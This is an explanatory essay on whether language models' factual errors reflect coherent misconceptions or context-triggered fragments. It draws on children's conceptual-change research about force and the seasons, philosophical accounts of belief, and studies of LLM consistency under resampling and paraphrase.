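# Are language models' factual errors coherent misconceptions or fragments of knowledge?

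## What it would mean for a model to hold a misconception

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. They answer many factual questions correctly and some wrongly. Most accuracy tests only count the wrong answers, so they can't distinguish between two kinds of error. A wrong answer may be part of a stable but mistaken picture of the subject, which is roughly what science teachers mean by a misconception, or it may be an isolated fragment triggered by the wording of one question and unsupported by the model's other answers.

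Suppose a model is asked why summer is warm and answers that the Earth is nearer the Sun then. This is wrong. A hemisphere has summer when the tilt of the Earth's axis turns it towards the Sun, so that sunlight falls more steeply and the days are longer. The model could then be asked what season it is in Australia in July, and in which month the Earth is closest to the Sun. If distance caused the seasons, the whole planet would warm and cool together, so July would be summer in Sydney as well as in London, and the Earth would be closest to the Sun around July. In fact, July is midwinter in Sydney, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January.

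A model that gets both follow-ups wrong in this way has something like a theory, because anyone who knew about its first error could have predicted the other two. A model that answers "winter" and "January" has contradicted its own explanation twice, which suggests that its sentence about summer is an isolated error. Mixed results are harder to interpret. Suppose the model gets Australia right but puts the closest approach in July. It may have picked up the Australian winter from travel writing and never connected it with the Sun. Or it may have a subtler misconception, that the tilt makes summer by bringing one hemisphere *nearer* the Sun. (It does, by a few thousand kilometres in 150 million, which makes no noticeable difference.) Asking whether a planet on a perfectly circular orbit could have seasons would help, since the orbit theory implies that it could not and the tilt-brings-you-nearer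 theory implies that it could. Follow-up questions therefore have to be based on a definite guess about what the misconception is, rather than check a few related facts at random.

### How a model comes by its facts

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how language models are pretrained. Developers feed the model the opening of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly so that the actual next token would get a higher probability another time. Pretraining repeats this over a large part of the internet, and it gives the model most of what it can state about the world. The procedure doesn't mark which passages are true. The training text includes textbooks that explain the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's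 axis and forum posts that explain them by the Earth's distance from the sun, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue both.

Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is much shorter. In its best-known form, people rate several of the model's answers to the same request, and further training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning removes some of the errors a model has copied from its training text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

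When someone uses the model, the prompt is everything the model receives as input, including instructions the user never sees. The model processes the prompt through a long series of computations, called layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Researchers can record these, and some use them to train a "truth probe", a simple classifier meant to detect whether the model represents a statement as true. After the last layer, the model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token. A separate step draws one token from that set and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

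Because of that draw, the same prompt can produce different answers. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. The model had not fixed on one object during the game, and several continuations were consistent with the conversation so far. A false sentence about the seasons might likewise be just one of several possible continuations, or it might reflect a more stable misconception.

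### Four readings of a false answer

The false answer may express a coherent misconception, a wrong idea that produces the same pattern of error across the situations it covers. Holding a wrong idea firmly is not enough to make it a coherent misconception. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) separates how strongly a system holds a proposition from how much else depends on it. For example, it is very certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but little else depends on that fact. Similarly, a model could blame the Earth's distance from the Sun every time it was asked what causes summer, while none of its other answers depended on that idea. Repeating the question measures how firmly the model holds the idea, but finding out what depends on it requires related questions, such as when Australia has summer.

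A model's wrong answer may instead come from a fragment of knowledge triggered by context. It is true that being closer to a fire is warmer, and a question about summer heat may trigger that fragment, leading the model to say that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the sun. A question about summer in Sydney may trigger a different fragment. If so, the model would keep giving the same wrong answer when the question is put one way, but would give a different answer, which may well be right, when the setting changes. Researchers who study learning have long disputed whether untaught people hold theories or fragments like these.

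A model can also get a fact wrong that it has stored correctly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the article's text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions, which varied the wording and asked about the fact in both directions. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but not which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet they could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning. The scoring widens that gap, since one success is enough for a fact to count as encoded and one failure in four is enough for it to count as not known. The gap is still large, though,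 and reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know. If the seasons error were of this kind, the model would mention the tilt when it had room to reason, or when the prompt read like an astronomy textbook. It would need better access to what it has stored, and training it on more astronomy would help little.

The remaining possibility is that the model is imitating a speaker who would say the false thing. Every text in pretraining had an author, and knowing what kind of author helps a model predict the text. According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced the text so far. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that text by truthful and untruthful authors has recognisable features,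 from which a model can infer which kind of author it is continuing. As evidence, they found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on topics outside that set. A prompt that reads like careless homework might therefore lead a model to give a careless pupil's mistaken explanation of summer.

A model can imitate someone without firmly holding that person's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) give the example of a model playing Aristotle, which will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. They fine-tuned an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to answer as various historical figures, and it took on the identity in 98% of checks. They then put a false belief of the period into the model's own turn and asked whether it was sure, given that many experts disagreed. It stood by the claim only 14% of the time. A more thorough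 kind of character training raised that to 62%, so whether a model is acting a part or holding a view may depend on how far the training went.

Any of these readings has to explain an error better than the simpler possibility that the model does not know the answer and is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from some small correction terms, a model's error rate on such facts after pretraining is at least the share of them that appears exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth wrong. Fine-tuning may not stop the guessing, because most tests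 give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

Guesses tend to scatter, as the three birthdays did, but a guesser will repeat a wrong answer that is much more plausible than the rest, and "nearer the Sun" is very plausible. A steady wrong answer is therefore not enough to show a misconception. Guessing does not readily explain answers to *different* questions that all go wrong in the way one mistaken picture requires. Also, the bound applies to arbitrary facts, whereas the cause of the seasons is not arbitrary and is explained in an enormous amount of text. Ignorance is therefore a weaker explanation for an error about the seasons than for one about a stranger's date of birth.

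### What "belief" can mean for a model

Saying that a model holds a misconception treats it as having beliefs, and philosophers disagree about what having a belief requires, even in people. Many think a belief is a representation stored in the mind. Two other accounts are based on patterns of behavior, which makes them easier to apply to a system whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

One account of belief is interpretive. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it, means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. For example, if we see a woman boarding up her windows and stocking up on food, we suppose she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it captures a pattern in its behaviour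 that would otherwise be hard to see. He accepts that a good enough chess program would have beliefs in this sense.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, one of them the party game Werewolf, where a player has to work out who is secretly the werewolf. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs, such as a probability, a vote or a bet at stated odds. Then they tried to account for all 16 with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that (say) this player is the werewolf. Each yes-or-no decision could depend on z only through a simple rule,

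logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The rule guarantees that more belief always makes "yes" more likely. For highly capable models, a z inferred from some of the outputs put the others in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse.

This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for capable models, at least in decisions of this type. It doesn't show that they hold misconceptions, because all 16 outputs concern one unknown, while the seasons example depends on whether answers about separate matters (a cause, a country, a date) fit together.

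The other account is dispositional. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) argues that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to say so, to look there when you want one, to infer that there is beer in the house, to feel surprise if the shelf is empty, and so on indefinitely. A person can have some of these dispositions and lack others. His example is Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine when talking about a man. Schwitzgebel holds that she is in between believing the rule and not believing it, and that once we have described her dispositions, there is no further fact to discover about whether she believes it.

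Ellen is confident in each setting, but in opposite directions, so she is not simply unsure. An average error rate can't distinguish this from uncertainty. A model that is wrong 60% of the time may have a 60% chance of error on every question, or it may be reliably wrong in six settings out of ten and reliably right in the other four. Models do show Ellen's pattern. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

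Schwitzgebel's list includes conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. For models, it is safer to leave those out and use "belief" to mean a stable disposition to answer, reason and act as if a claim were true.

Some researchers argue that a bare language model knows nothing because, in Murray Shanahan's words, "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein, who quote him, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text. This reply seems right, but it shows only that models could have beliefs, and experiments are needed to tell whether a particular model does.

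Different kinds of error can be distinguished even if language models have no beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying system has no beliefs of its own and that a chatbot is role-playing "all the way down". But they grant that a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which names France as champions, behaves comparably to a person who is mistaken in good faith.

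A separate question is whether the belief would belong to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which stretch preceded them, so two conversations with one model can arrive at different views. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds the persona a model has taken on as another possible holder. For factual errors, the holder of interest is usually the model itself, since a mistake that appears in only one conversation is hardly a misconception.

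Whether a model holds a misconception or a fragment affects how we can predict and correct its errors. If it has the distance theory of the seasons, a teacher could list in advance the questions it will get wrong, down to when Australian farmers harvest their wheat. If it has a fragment, someone has to find the contexts that trigger the error one at a time. Correcting the error depends on how beliefs are stored, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two possibilities. Beliefs might be stored like a map, where moving a mountain north changes its distance from everything else at once, or like a list of sentences, where correcting one line leaves the others unchanged until someone works out the consequences. If the error is map-like, teaching the model about the tilt of Earth's axis could also correct its answers about Australia and about when Earth is closest to the sun. If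 it is list-like, the model would explain summer correctly but might still say that Earth is closest to the sun in July.

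## Studies of human learners: intuitive theories or knowledge in pieces

Science teachers also have to correct wrong answers without knowing what produced them. Researchers who study this problem call their subject conceptual change, which means learning that reorganises a person's existing ideas and doesn't just add facts to them. They agree that pupils arrive with their own ideas about how the world works, but disagree about whether those ideas form theories or a large collection of fragments. A standard example in the dispute is a coin tossed straight up.

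Once a tossed coin has left the hand, the only force on it (air resistance aside) is gravity, which slows it on the way up and speeds it up on the way down. Many students see two forces. *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) describes their explanation, in which the hand gives the coin an upward force that at first overcomes gravity. That force dies away until it balances gravity at the top, and then gravity takes over. Newton's physics has no such upward force, because a moving object needs no force to keep moving.

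The error is common even among people who chose to study physics. Ioannides and Vosniadou report in *The Changing Meanings of Force* that John Clement asked 34 first-year engineering students to draw the forces on a tossed coin. Only 12% drew them correctly, and 90% of the rest drew gravity plus an upward force.

### Two explanations of the tossed coin

In 1983 the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that these students hold an intuitive theory, a small set of connected everyday ideas that a person consistently uses to explain a domain. In the "impetus theory" he described, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, that keeps it moving. The impetus gradually fades, on its own or through outside influences, so the object slows down and stops.

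The fourteenth-century scholar Jean Buridan explained the flight of projectiles in much the same way. Students who hold the theory should apply it to anything someone sets in motion, and some evidence suggests that they do. Researchers in New Zealand showed 7- to 19-year-olds a drawing of a golf ball in flight, and more than half said that a force inside the ball was acting in the direction of its motion. One said it was the force from the golf stick, slowly dying out.

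diSessa, an education researcher at Berkeley, explains the same answers without a theory. On his view, "knowledge in pieces", untaught physics consists mostly of hundreds or thousands of small elements, each triggered by particular contexts. He calls them phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. One is that more effort gives more result. People see this so often that they feel it needs no explanation, and they are puzzled only when something seems to break it. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, argue that the "impetus theory" is really about half a dozen p-prims that come together in one class of situations. The coin plausibly brings up the ideas that effects die away, that opposed influences can balance and that the stronger influence wins. Another situation may bring up only some of these, or none.

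Both accounts predict the two-force answer, so the coin problem alone can't distinguish between them. They make different predictions about how the same student will answer questions about other moving objects. In 1987 Michael Ranney compared two problems that a physicist would treat as the same: a pendulum bob that comes loose in mid-swing, and a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. According to diSessa and colleagues, only 20% of his subjects predicted matching paths. Even when people had said the two situations were "fundamentally similar", only 31% of the paths they drew were the same for both.

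People applying one theory of motion seem unlikely to do this. However, the amount of inconsistency depends on whether researchers ask for predictions or explanations. When Anderson and colleagues (1992) varied features such as mass and speed in problems like McCloskey's, students' predictions shifted with the details, but their explanations stayed fairly consistent. Someone can evidently give the same explanation every time without using it to make predictions.

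### Framework theories and wrong categories

The psychologist Stella Vosniadou looks for consistency at a deeper level than McCloskey did. She holds that by the time children start school they have a framework theory, made up of basic assumptions about physical objects that they are largely unaware of making. They assume, for example, that unsupported things fall down, and that motion needs explaining but rest does not. These assumptions limit the more specific explanations children form. A child who hears that the Earth is round, but assumes that things fall "down", may decide that the Earth is round like a pancake and that people live on top.

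Vosniadou calls this a synthetic model, in which the child has absorbed part of the scientific account but kept the assumptions that conflict with it. Nobody teaches children that the Earth is shaped like a pancake, so this kind of answer is better evidence of an underlying system than a common error, which a child can pick up from someone else.

Micheline Chi argues instead that some scientific ideas are hard to learn because people put the concept in the wrong basic category. Beginners treat force and heat as kinds of stuff, whereas physicists treat them as processes. This fits the tossed coin well, since people imagine the upward force as a supply that the hand puts into the coin and the coin uses up. Chi's remedy is to teach the new category first, so that students can then place the new concept in it. Ioannides and Vosniadou agree that children misclassify force, but they doubt that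 learning consists of a single change of category. They expected many smaller changes of belief, and looked for them in children of different ages.

### What 105 Greek children meant by "force"

Ioannides and Vosniadou interviewed 105 children aged 4 to 15 at one school in Thessaloniki. Each interview took 20 to 25 minutes and used 27 drawings of objects, mostly stones and balloons of different sizes. The objects stood on the ground or on a hilltop, fell, or flew through the air after a man had thrown them. In some drawings a man pushed a stone or balloon that did not move. For each drawing the interviewer asked whether there was a force on the object and why. Seven of the questions asked the child to compare two cases.

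Ioannides and Vosniadou then worked out how children would answer if they used one meaning of "force" throughout, and compared the real answers with these patterns. They began with four meanings: a strength inside big or heavy objects ("internal force"), something objects acquire when set moving ("acquired force"), a push or pull, and gravity. Many children's answers fitted none of these, so the researchers added combinations. The table shows how many children in each school year fitted each meaning.

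| Where the child thinks there is a force | Kindergarten (15 children) | 4th grade (30) | 6th grade (30) | 9th grade (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside big or heavy objects | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside big or heavy objects, but less or none if they move or could easily fall | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside big or heavy objects, with extra force in moving ones | 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Only in moving objects | 0 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
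| In moving objects, and on anything that someone pushes or pulls | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Only on things that someone pushes or pulls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gravity, together with other forces | 0 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| No consistent meaning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Kiriaki, in kindergarten, said there was a force on the big stone because it was heavy and children couldn't hold it, but none on the balloon because it was light. She thought a falling stone had the same force as a similar stone on the ground. Stavros, a ninth-grader, said there was no force on the stone on the ground because it wasn't moving, but there was one on a falling stone and on a stone that a man was trying to push. The answers of 93 of the 105 children (88.6%) fitted one of the seven meanings of force.

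The children's answers are impressively orderly, and the change with age is easy to follow. But the researchers settled on the combined meanings after seeing the answers, then used those meanings to classify the same children. A stricter test would fix the categories first and then apply them to new children.

The combinations also make it easier for a child to count as consistent. Of the 93 consistent children, 59 held a meaning that joins two or more kinds of force, such as one for heavy things at rest and another for things in motion. A child who always keeps to that division answers predictably, but so would a child with two separate fragments that different drawings reliably triggered. Ioannides and Vosniadou themselves point out that internal and acquired force don't fit together well. If a stone's inner strength lets it resist a push, a thrown stone shouldn't have any. They suggest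 that children eventually notice the conflict and give up the idea of internal force.

### Repeating the interview in the United States

diSessa and colleagues put a shortened version of the interview to 30 American children and teenagers, from preschool to high school. They grouped the questions into ten sets, each with two situations and a comparison, and alternated between asking about a "force" and asking about a "push or pull". They scored only the answers and ignored the explanations, which should have made it easier to fit one of the Greek meanings. For each child they counted the sets that didn't match.

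Only 5 of the 30 subjects matched a meaning completely, and all 5 matched the loose category of gravity together with other forces. Because the preschoolers were hard to score, the researchers also looked at the 21 older subjects alone and allowed two mismatches in ten. Even then, only 10 fitted any meaning, and 9 of those fitted gravity with other forces. The difference from the Greek result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

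It doesn't seem to come from the changes to the interview either. Leaving out the additional comparison questions changed almost nothing. Among the older subjects, 10–15% answered differently when "push or pull" replaced "force", but 4 of the 21 also changed their answer when the interviewer repeated a question word for word.

To check whether the Americans were using consistent meanings that the Greek categories had missed, the researchers compared every subject's answers with everyone else's. If 27 of the 30 had each consistently used one of seven meanings, the researchers would have found at least 39 pairs of subjects with matching answers. They found 11, whereas random answering would have produced almost none. They estimate that they would need 15 to 20 different patterns to describe the 30 people.

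This is strong evidence against the idea that most children share a handful of theories. It is weaker evidence against the idea that individual children have theories at all, because 30 people who disagree with one another could each be consistent. To find out whether they are, researchers have to compare one person's responses across situations that the proposed theory treats alike.

The American team did some of this in an extension study with real objects. They asked about a ball moving in a circle, either on the end of a string or inside a circular tube. The two cases don't differ in any of the features in the Greek meanings, such as size, weight or motion, yet 12 of 18 older subjects said that the forces differed. The team also leaned one block against another of a different size. When they swapped which block leaned, 13 of 19 subjects changed their answers about the forces between the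 blocks, often because they saw the leaning block as doing the pushing. Eight subjects from the gravity category gave seven different patterns of answers.

In another task the researchers struck a bell and asked whether any force was present while it rang. About half of the school-age subjects described a force of vibration, and several said it spread outwards from the bell or moved around inside it. None of the Greek meanings allows for a force that travels by itself. This force doesn't fit easily into Chi's categories either, since it is neither quite a substance nor a process in the physicist's sense.

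The clearest result came from a question about a yo-yo. Every subject who answered said that a block moves in the direction of a push, but all six high school students said that a yo-yo would roll away from a gentle pull on its string. It actually rolls towards the pull. Younger children got this right more often, probably because they had not yet learned to expect round things to spin when pulled. The older students had apparently learned something true about spinning and applied it where it didn't hold.

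The extension shows that the Greek meanings leave out much of what children think about forces. It is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because a child might have a richer theory in which strings pull and tubes only guide, and that theory would predict different answers for strings and tubes. diSessa and colleagues reply that anyone who proposes such a theory has to state it in enough detail to test. Any hypothesis about what a language model believes has to meet the same requirement.

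### What "coherent" leaves unsaid

DiSessa and colleagues think part of the problem is that neither "coherent" nor "fragmented" has a clear meaning. They want researchers to specify an idea's contextuality, the range of contexts in which a person applies it. This is hard because people disagree about which contexts are the same. To a physicist, a ball on a string and a ball in a tube pose the same problem. Some of the preschoolers thought that a block's colour affected the force on it, so two blocks that the researchers considered identical were different cases to them. Everyday thinking also joins things that physics separates. People speak of balance in a pair of scales and in someone's karma, but the physicist's notion covers only the scales. Physics therefore looks fragmented from the point of view of everyday thinking, and vice versa.

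Relational structure, or how the elements of an idea support or imply one another, is a separate matter. One person might have many ideas that follow strictly from a few principles, while another has only a few ideas, connected by loose analogy. It is unclear which of them the word "coherent" describes. The American team admits that its interviews provide almost no evidence about relational structure, and the Greek interviews have the same limitation. Both teams recorded where children saw forces, but neither tested whether a child who gave up one idea would give up another that depended on it.

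Researchers also need to say how fully they are describing a concept. A complete account of what someone means by "force" would cover when a force exists, roughly how large it is, what sort of thing it is, what it causes and how several forces combine. Ioannides and Vosniadou deal mostly with when a force exists and partly with its size. A less detailed description is easier to match, which helps explain why "gravity together with other forces" fitted so many people who otherwise disagreed.

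diSessa and his co-authors don't claim that every subject will look like mechanics. They designed the theory of p-prims for areas where people have rich everyday experience, and pushing and throwing are much more familiar than the shape of the Earth. Vosniadou's earlier work on the Earth and on day and night found a few well-defined models, and a study of ideas about evolution by Samarapungavan and Wiers (1997) classed about 80% of its subjects as consistent. The cause of the seasons is in this respect more like the shape of the Earth than like a tossed coin.

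### Later studies and the narrowing of the dispute

Vosniadou had encouraged diSessa to run the American study. When its results came out so differently, the two discussed whether differences in the scoring or between the children could explain the gap, according to *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark, Menekse and colleagues, 2013). Language was one possible explanation, because the Greek word for force, *dynamis*, also means strength or power. A Greek five-year-old who says there is a force in a heavy stone may just mean that the stone is strong.

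Clark and his co-workers followed up both suggestions. Ozdemir and Clark (2009) gave Turkish children the shortened interview and scored the answers by both teams' methods. The children's consistency fell between that of the Americans and the Greeks, but closer to the Americans, and the scoring method made little difference. A larger study covered 201 students in the United States, Mexico, China, the Philippines and Turkey. Consistency varied somewhat between countries, but too little to explain the original disagreement, and the overall results were again closer to the earlier American results.

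Schools in the United States vary a lot, so Clark and colleagues studied students in Turkey, where the state sets the curriculum, the textbooks and much of teachers' training. They compared 32 students in one city with 46 in another and found no significant difference in how consistent the students were or in what they meant by force. Age and high school specialisation did make a difference. This suggests that schooling matters, although with so few students the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the cities.

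Language may also affect how coherent children's answers are. *The effect of language on the coherence of children's conceptions of force* (2023) used the Greek interview with 185 primary school children in Saudi Arabia. Children who spoke only Arabic gave more coherent answers than children who spoke only English, and bilingual children came in between. The English-only children probably differed from the Arabic-only children in other ways, including the schools they attended, so language may not be the whole cause. Still, we would expect this order if some of the apparent coherence came from the word for force. A multilingual model could show the same effect, and testing it only in English would miss it.

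Vosniadou and her opponents have both changed their positions since 2002. Clark and colleagues describe a 2013 article in which she lists what the framework theory and knowledge in pieces now have in common. Both predict that learners will be consistent in some respects and fragmented in others. The two sides still disagree about which elements most influence the rest, and how stable combinations of elements form and break up. *Assembly required* (2023), which followed four students as they learned about force, warns teachers and researchers against assuming that an idea they detect is stable or a single unit.

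### What teaching does to old ideas

The two views suggest different ways of teaching. If students hold a theory, a teacher can try to argue them out of it by showing them cases it gets wrong. If they have hundreds of fragments, there are too many to refute one at a time, and the teacher does better to build on the useful ones. Most students, for instance, deny that a table pushes up on a book but accept that a spring would. Brown and Clement (1989) found that about 20 minutes of teaching could get students to see a hard surface as slightly springy, and that they continued to see it that way afterwards. This fits the fragment view, since the teaching built on a minor idea that students already had. But classroom success doesn't settle which view is right, because diSessa concedes that almost every teaching method inspired by this research works and none is clearly better than the others.

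Ordinary science lessons often leave the old idea in place. Greek schools teach Newton's mechanics, yet none of the children Ioannides and Vosniadou interviewed showed a full grasp of it. Of the 30 ninth-graders, 26 had a "synthetic meaning" of force, which added pushes and pulls, or gravity, to the older idea that moving things contain a force. Every student who mentioned gravity still thought that a thrown stone also carried a force from the thrower. The researchers conclude that teaching made the children's ideas less coherent because it added new material without reorganising the old. However, they compared children of different ages rather than following the same children over time. Clement similarly found that, at the end of a mechanics course, only 28% of one group of engineering students and 30% of another drew the forces on the coin correctly.

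Learning the right answer may not remove the old idea. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) asked adults with many years of science education to judge statements true or false as fast as they could. Some statements fit both science and a child's intuition, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". Others used the same relation but went against intuition, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". In all ten subjects tested, from fractions to evolution, people were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed. Shtulman and Harrington (2016) found the same pattern in older adults, who had learned the science decades before.

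The delay suggests that the childhood idea survives alongside the scientific one and has to be overruled each time. diSessa notes something similar in biology, where adults who understand the body as a mechanism still sometimes reason, as young children do, in terms of a vital force. The delay doesn't show how much of the old idea survives, because it could be caused by a whole theory or by a single fragment, such as the impression that the sun moves across the sky. But it does show that a correct answer given without hurry is poor evidence that the earlier belief has gone.

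### Turning the dispute into tests for a model

If a model attributes summer to the Earth's distance from the Sun, an experimenter can reword the question many times and ask related ones. To see whether the idea transfers, the experimenter can give the model a task that depends on the idea but doesn't mention it, such as writing a program that simulates Sydney's temperature over a year. Finally, the experimenter can correct the model and then test it in a different context. The table shows what each interpretation of the error predicts.

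| Test | Coherent misconception | Fragment triggered by context | Correct fact stored but not recalled | Imitation of a mistaken speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question in many wordings | Nearly always the same wrong answer | Wrong only in wordings that trigger the fragment | Wrong on bare questions, right with cues or room to reason | Wrong when the prompt suggests a careless or ignorant speaker |
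| Related questions | Wrong in the ways the mistaken idea requires | Often right, and in conflict with the first answer | Mostly right, apart from other facts that are hard to recall | Wrong in ways that suit the speaker, and right when the speaker changes |
| New task | The mistaken idea shapes the result | The error appears only if the task resembles the trigger | Often right, since working through the task brings up the fact | Depends on whose work the task seems to call for |
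| After correction | Resists or blends the correction with the old idea; if the idea goes, related errors go too | Right where corrected, still wrong in other contexts that trigger the fragment | A reminder is enough, and related answers improve | Right until the prompt brings the speaker back |

Some of these predictions are similar. A model imitating someone who holds a misconception can answer a long series of related questions consistently, so the imitation may look like a coherent misconception until the experimenter changes the prompt. Fragments and failures of recall both make answers vary with the wording of the question. More time to reason should usually help a model that has stored the right explanation but failed to recall it, while a model with only fragments may just produce another fragment.

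The comparison between language models and children has several weaknesses. Children get many of their ideas about force from pushing and throwing things, and diSessa and colleagues suspect that p-prims are closer to images and bodily sensations than to sentences. A language model learns from text that other people wrote. If its output describes a fading force in a tossed coin, the description may come from people who believed in that force or from a physics teacher warning against the idea. Similarly, a pancake-shaped Earth is stronger evidence of a coherent misconception when it comes from a child who has never heard of one than when it comes from a model, whose training text may well include Vosniadou's work.

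A model also has no untaught stage like the kindergarten children's. Its pretraining text mixes the mistake with the correction, so the model is more like Shtulman and Valcarcel's adults than like a five-year-old. Their method doesn't carry over directly, though, because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token and so can't take longer over one, as a person would.

Models are much easier than children to study by repeating a question. When 4 of the 21 older American children changed their answer to a repeated question, the researchers couldn't tell whether they had made a slip or noticed something new, and asking again would have made the children wonder what was wrong with their first answer. An experimenter can ask a model the same question thousands of times, each in a new conversation with no memory of the others, and so measure how much its answers vary before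 changing the wording.

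## Asking the same question many times and in many wordings

One way to repeat a question is resampling, or sending an identical prompt many times, each in a new conversation. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At high temperatures the model often outputs less probable tokens, and at zero it always outputs the most probable one. The other way is to paraphrase the question, usually with the temperature at zero ("deterministic decoding"), so that any change in the answer comes from the wording.

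A model with only a fragment of knowledge might cite the Earth's distance from the Sun every time someone asks why summer is hot, but cite the Earth's tilt every time someone asks what causes the seasons.

Paraphrasing with deterministic decoding can't identify this pattern by itself. If a model gives the two explanations probabilities of 51% and 49%, it will always output the first, but a trivial change of wording can reverse the order and flip the answer. The answer would also flip if the model strongly favored a different explanation under each wording. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to sample several answers to every wording, and most studies only paraphrase or only resample.

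### Rewording factual questions

In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked seven models for the birth dates of 128 people, with the temperature at or near zero. They worded each question 32 ways, varying only details such as "date" or "day". The most consistent model, GPT-4 as it was in July 2023, gave matching dates for about 70% of pairs of wordings. Models were more consistent about people whose Wikipedia pages had more readers. GPT-4 was right 54% of the time overall, but 91% of the time when all 32 answers agreed. Falcon-7B, a weaker model, gave the same date in all 32 answers for 20 people and was right about one of them.

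Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions more thoroughly and checked that the meaning stayed the same. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, for example by reordering clauses or adopting a casual tone, and threw out any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second model checked whether the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Five people judged about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the automatic checks 92–98% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

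The researchers tested 13 models on two mathematics benchmarks and two factual ones. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions about things that many people get wrong. Other models graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Rewording the questions barely changed overall accuracy. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of SimpleQA questions right in the original wording and an average of 37.4% across the paraphrases. Results on individual questions changed much more, as the table shows for three of the models.

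| | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | GPT-4o, SimpleQA | GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | Qwen-3 32B, SimpleQA | Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original wording | 38.3% | 76.3% | 19.8% | 56.6% | 4.2% | 65.2% |
| Right on average across wordings | 37.4% | 73.7% | 17.4% | 55.8% | 4.0% | 61.3% |
| Right in at least one wording | 49.2% | 85.7% | 31.0% | 72.2% | 8.7% | 75.5% |
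| Right in every wording | 25.0% | 58.5% | 7.6% | 40.2% | 1.6% | 44.1% |
| Sets of paraphrases with more than one label | 29.7% | 21.0% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 35.5% | 25.8% |
| Questions failed in the original wording but right in another | 20.4% | 44.8% | 16.3% | 39.5% | 5.0% | 36.3% |

GPT-4.1's answers received more than one label on 29.7% of the SimpleQA sets and 21.0% of the TruthfulQA sets. These percentages appear to exclude answers to the original wording. Including them would raise the figures to about 39% and 30%, judging from the detailed results.

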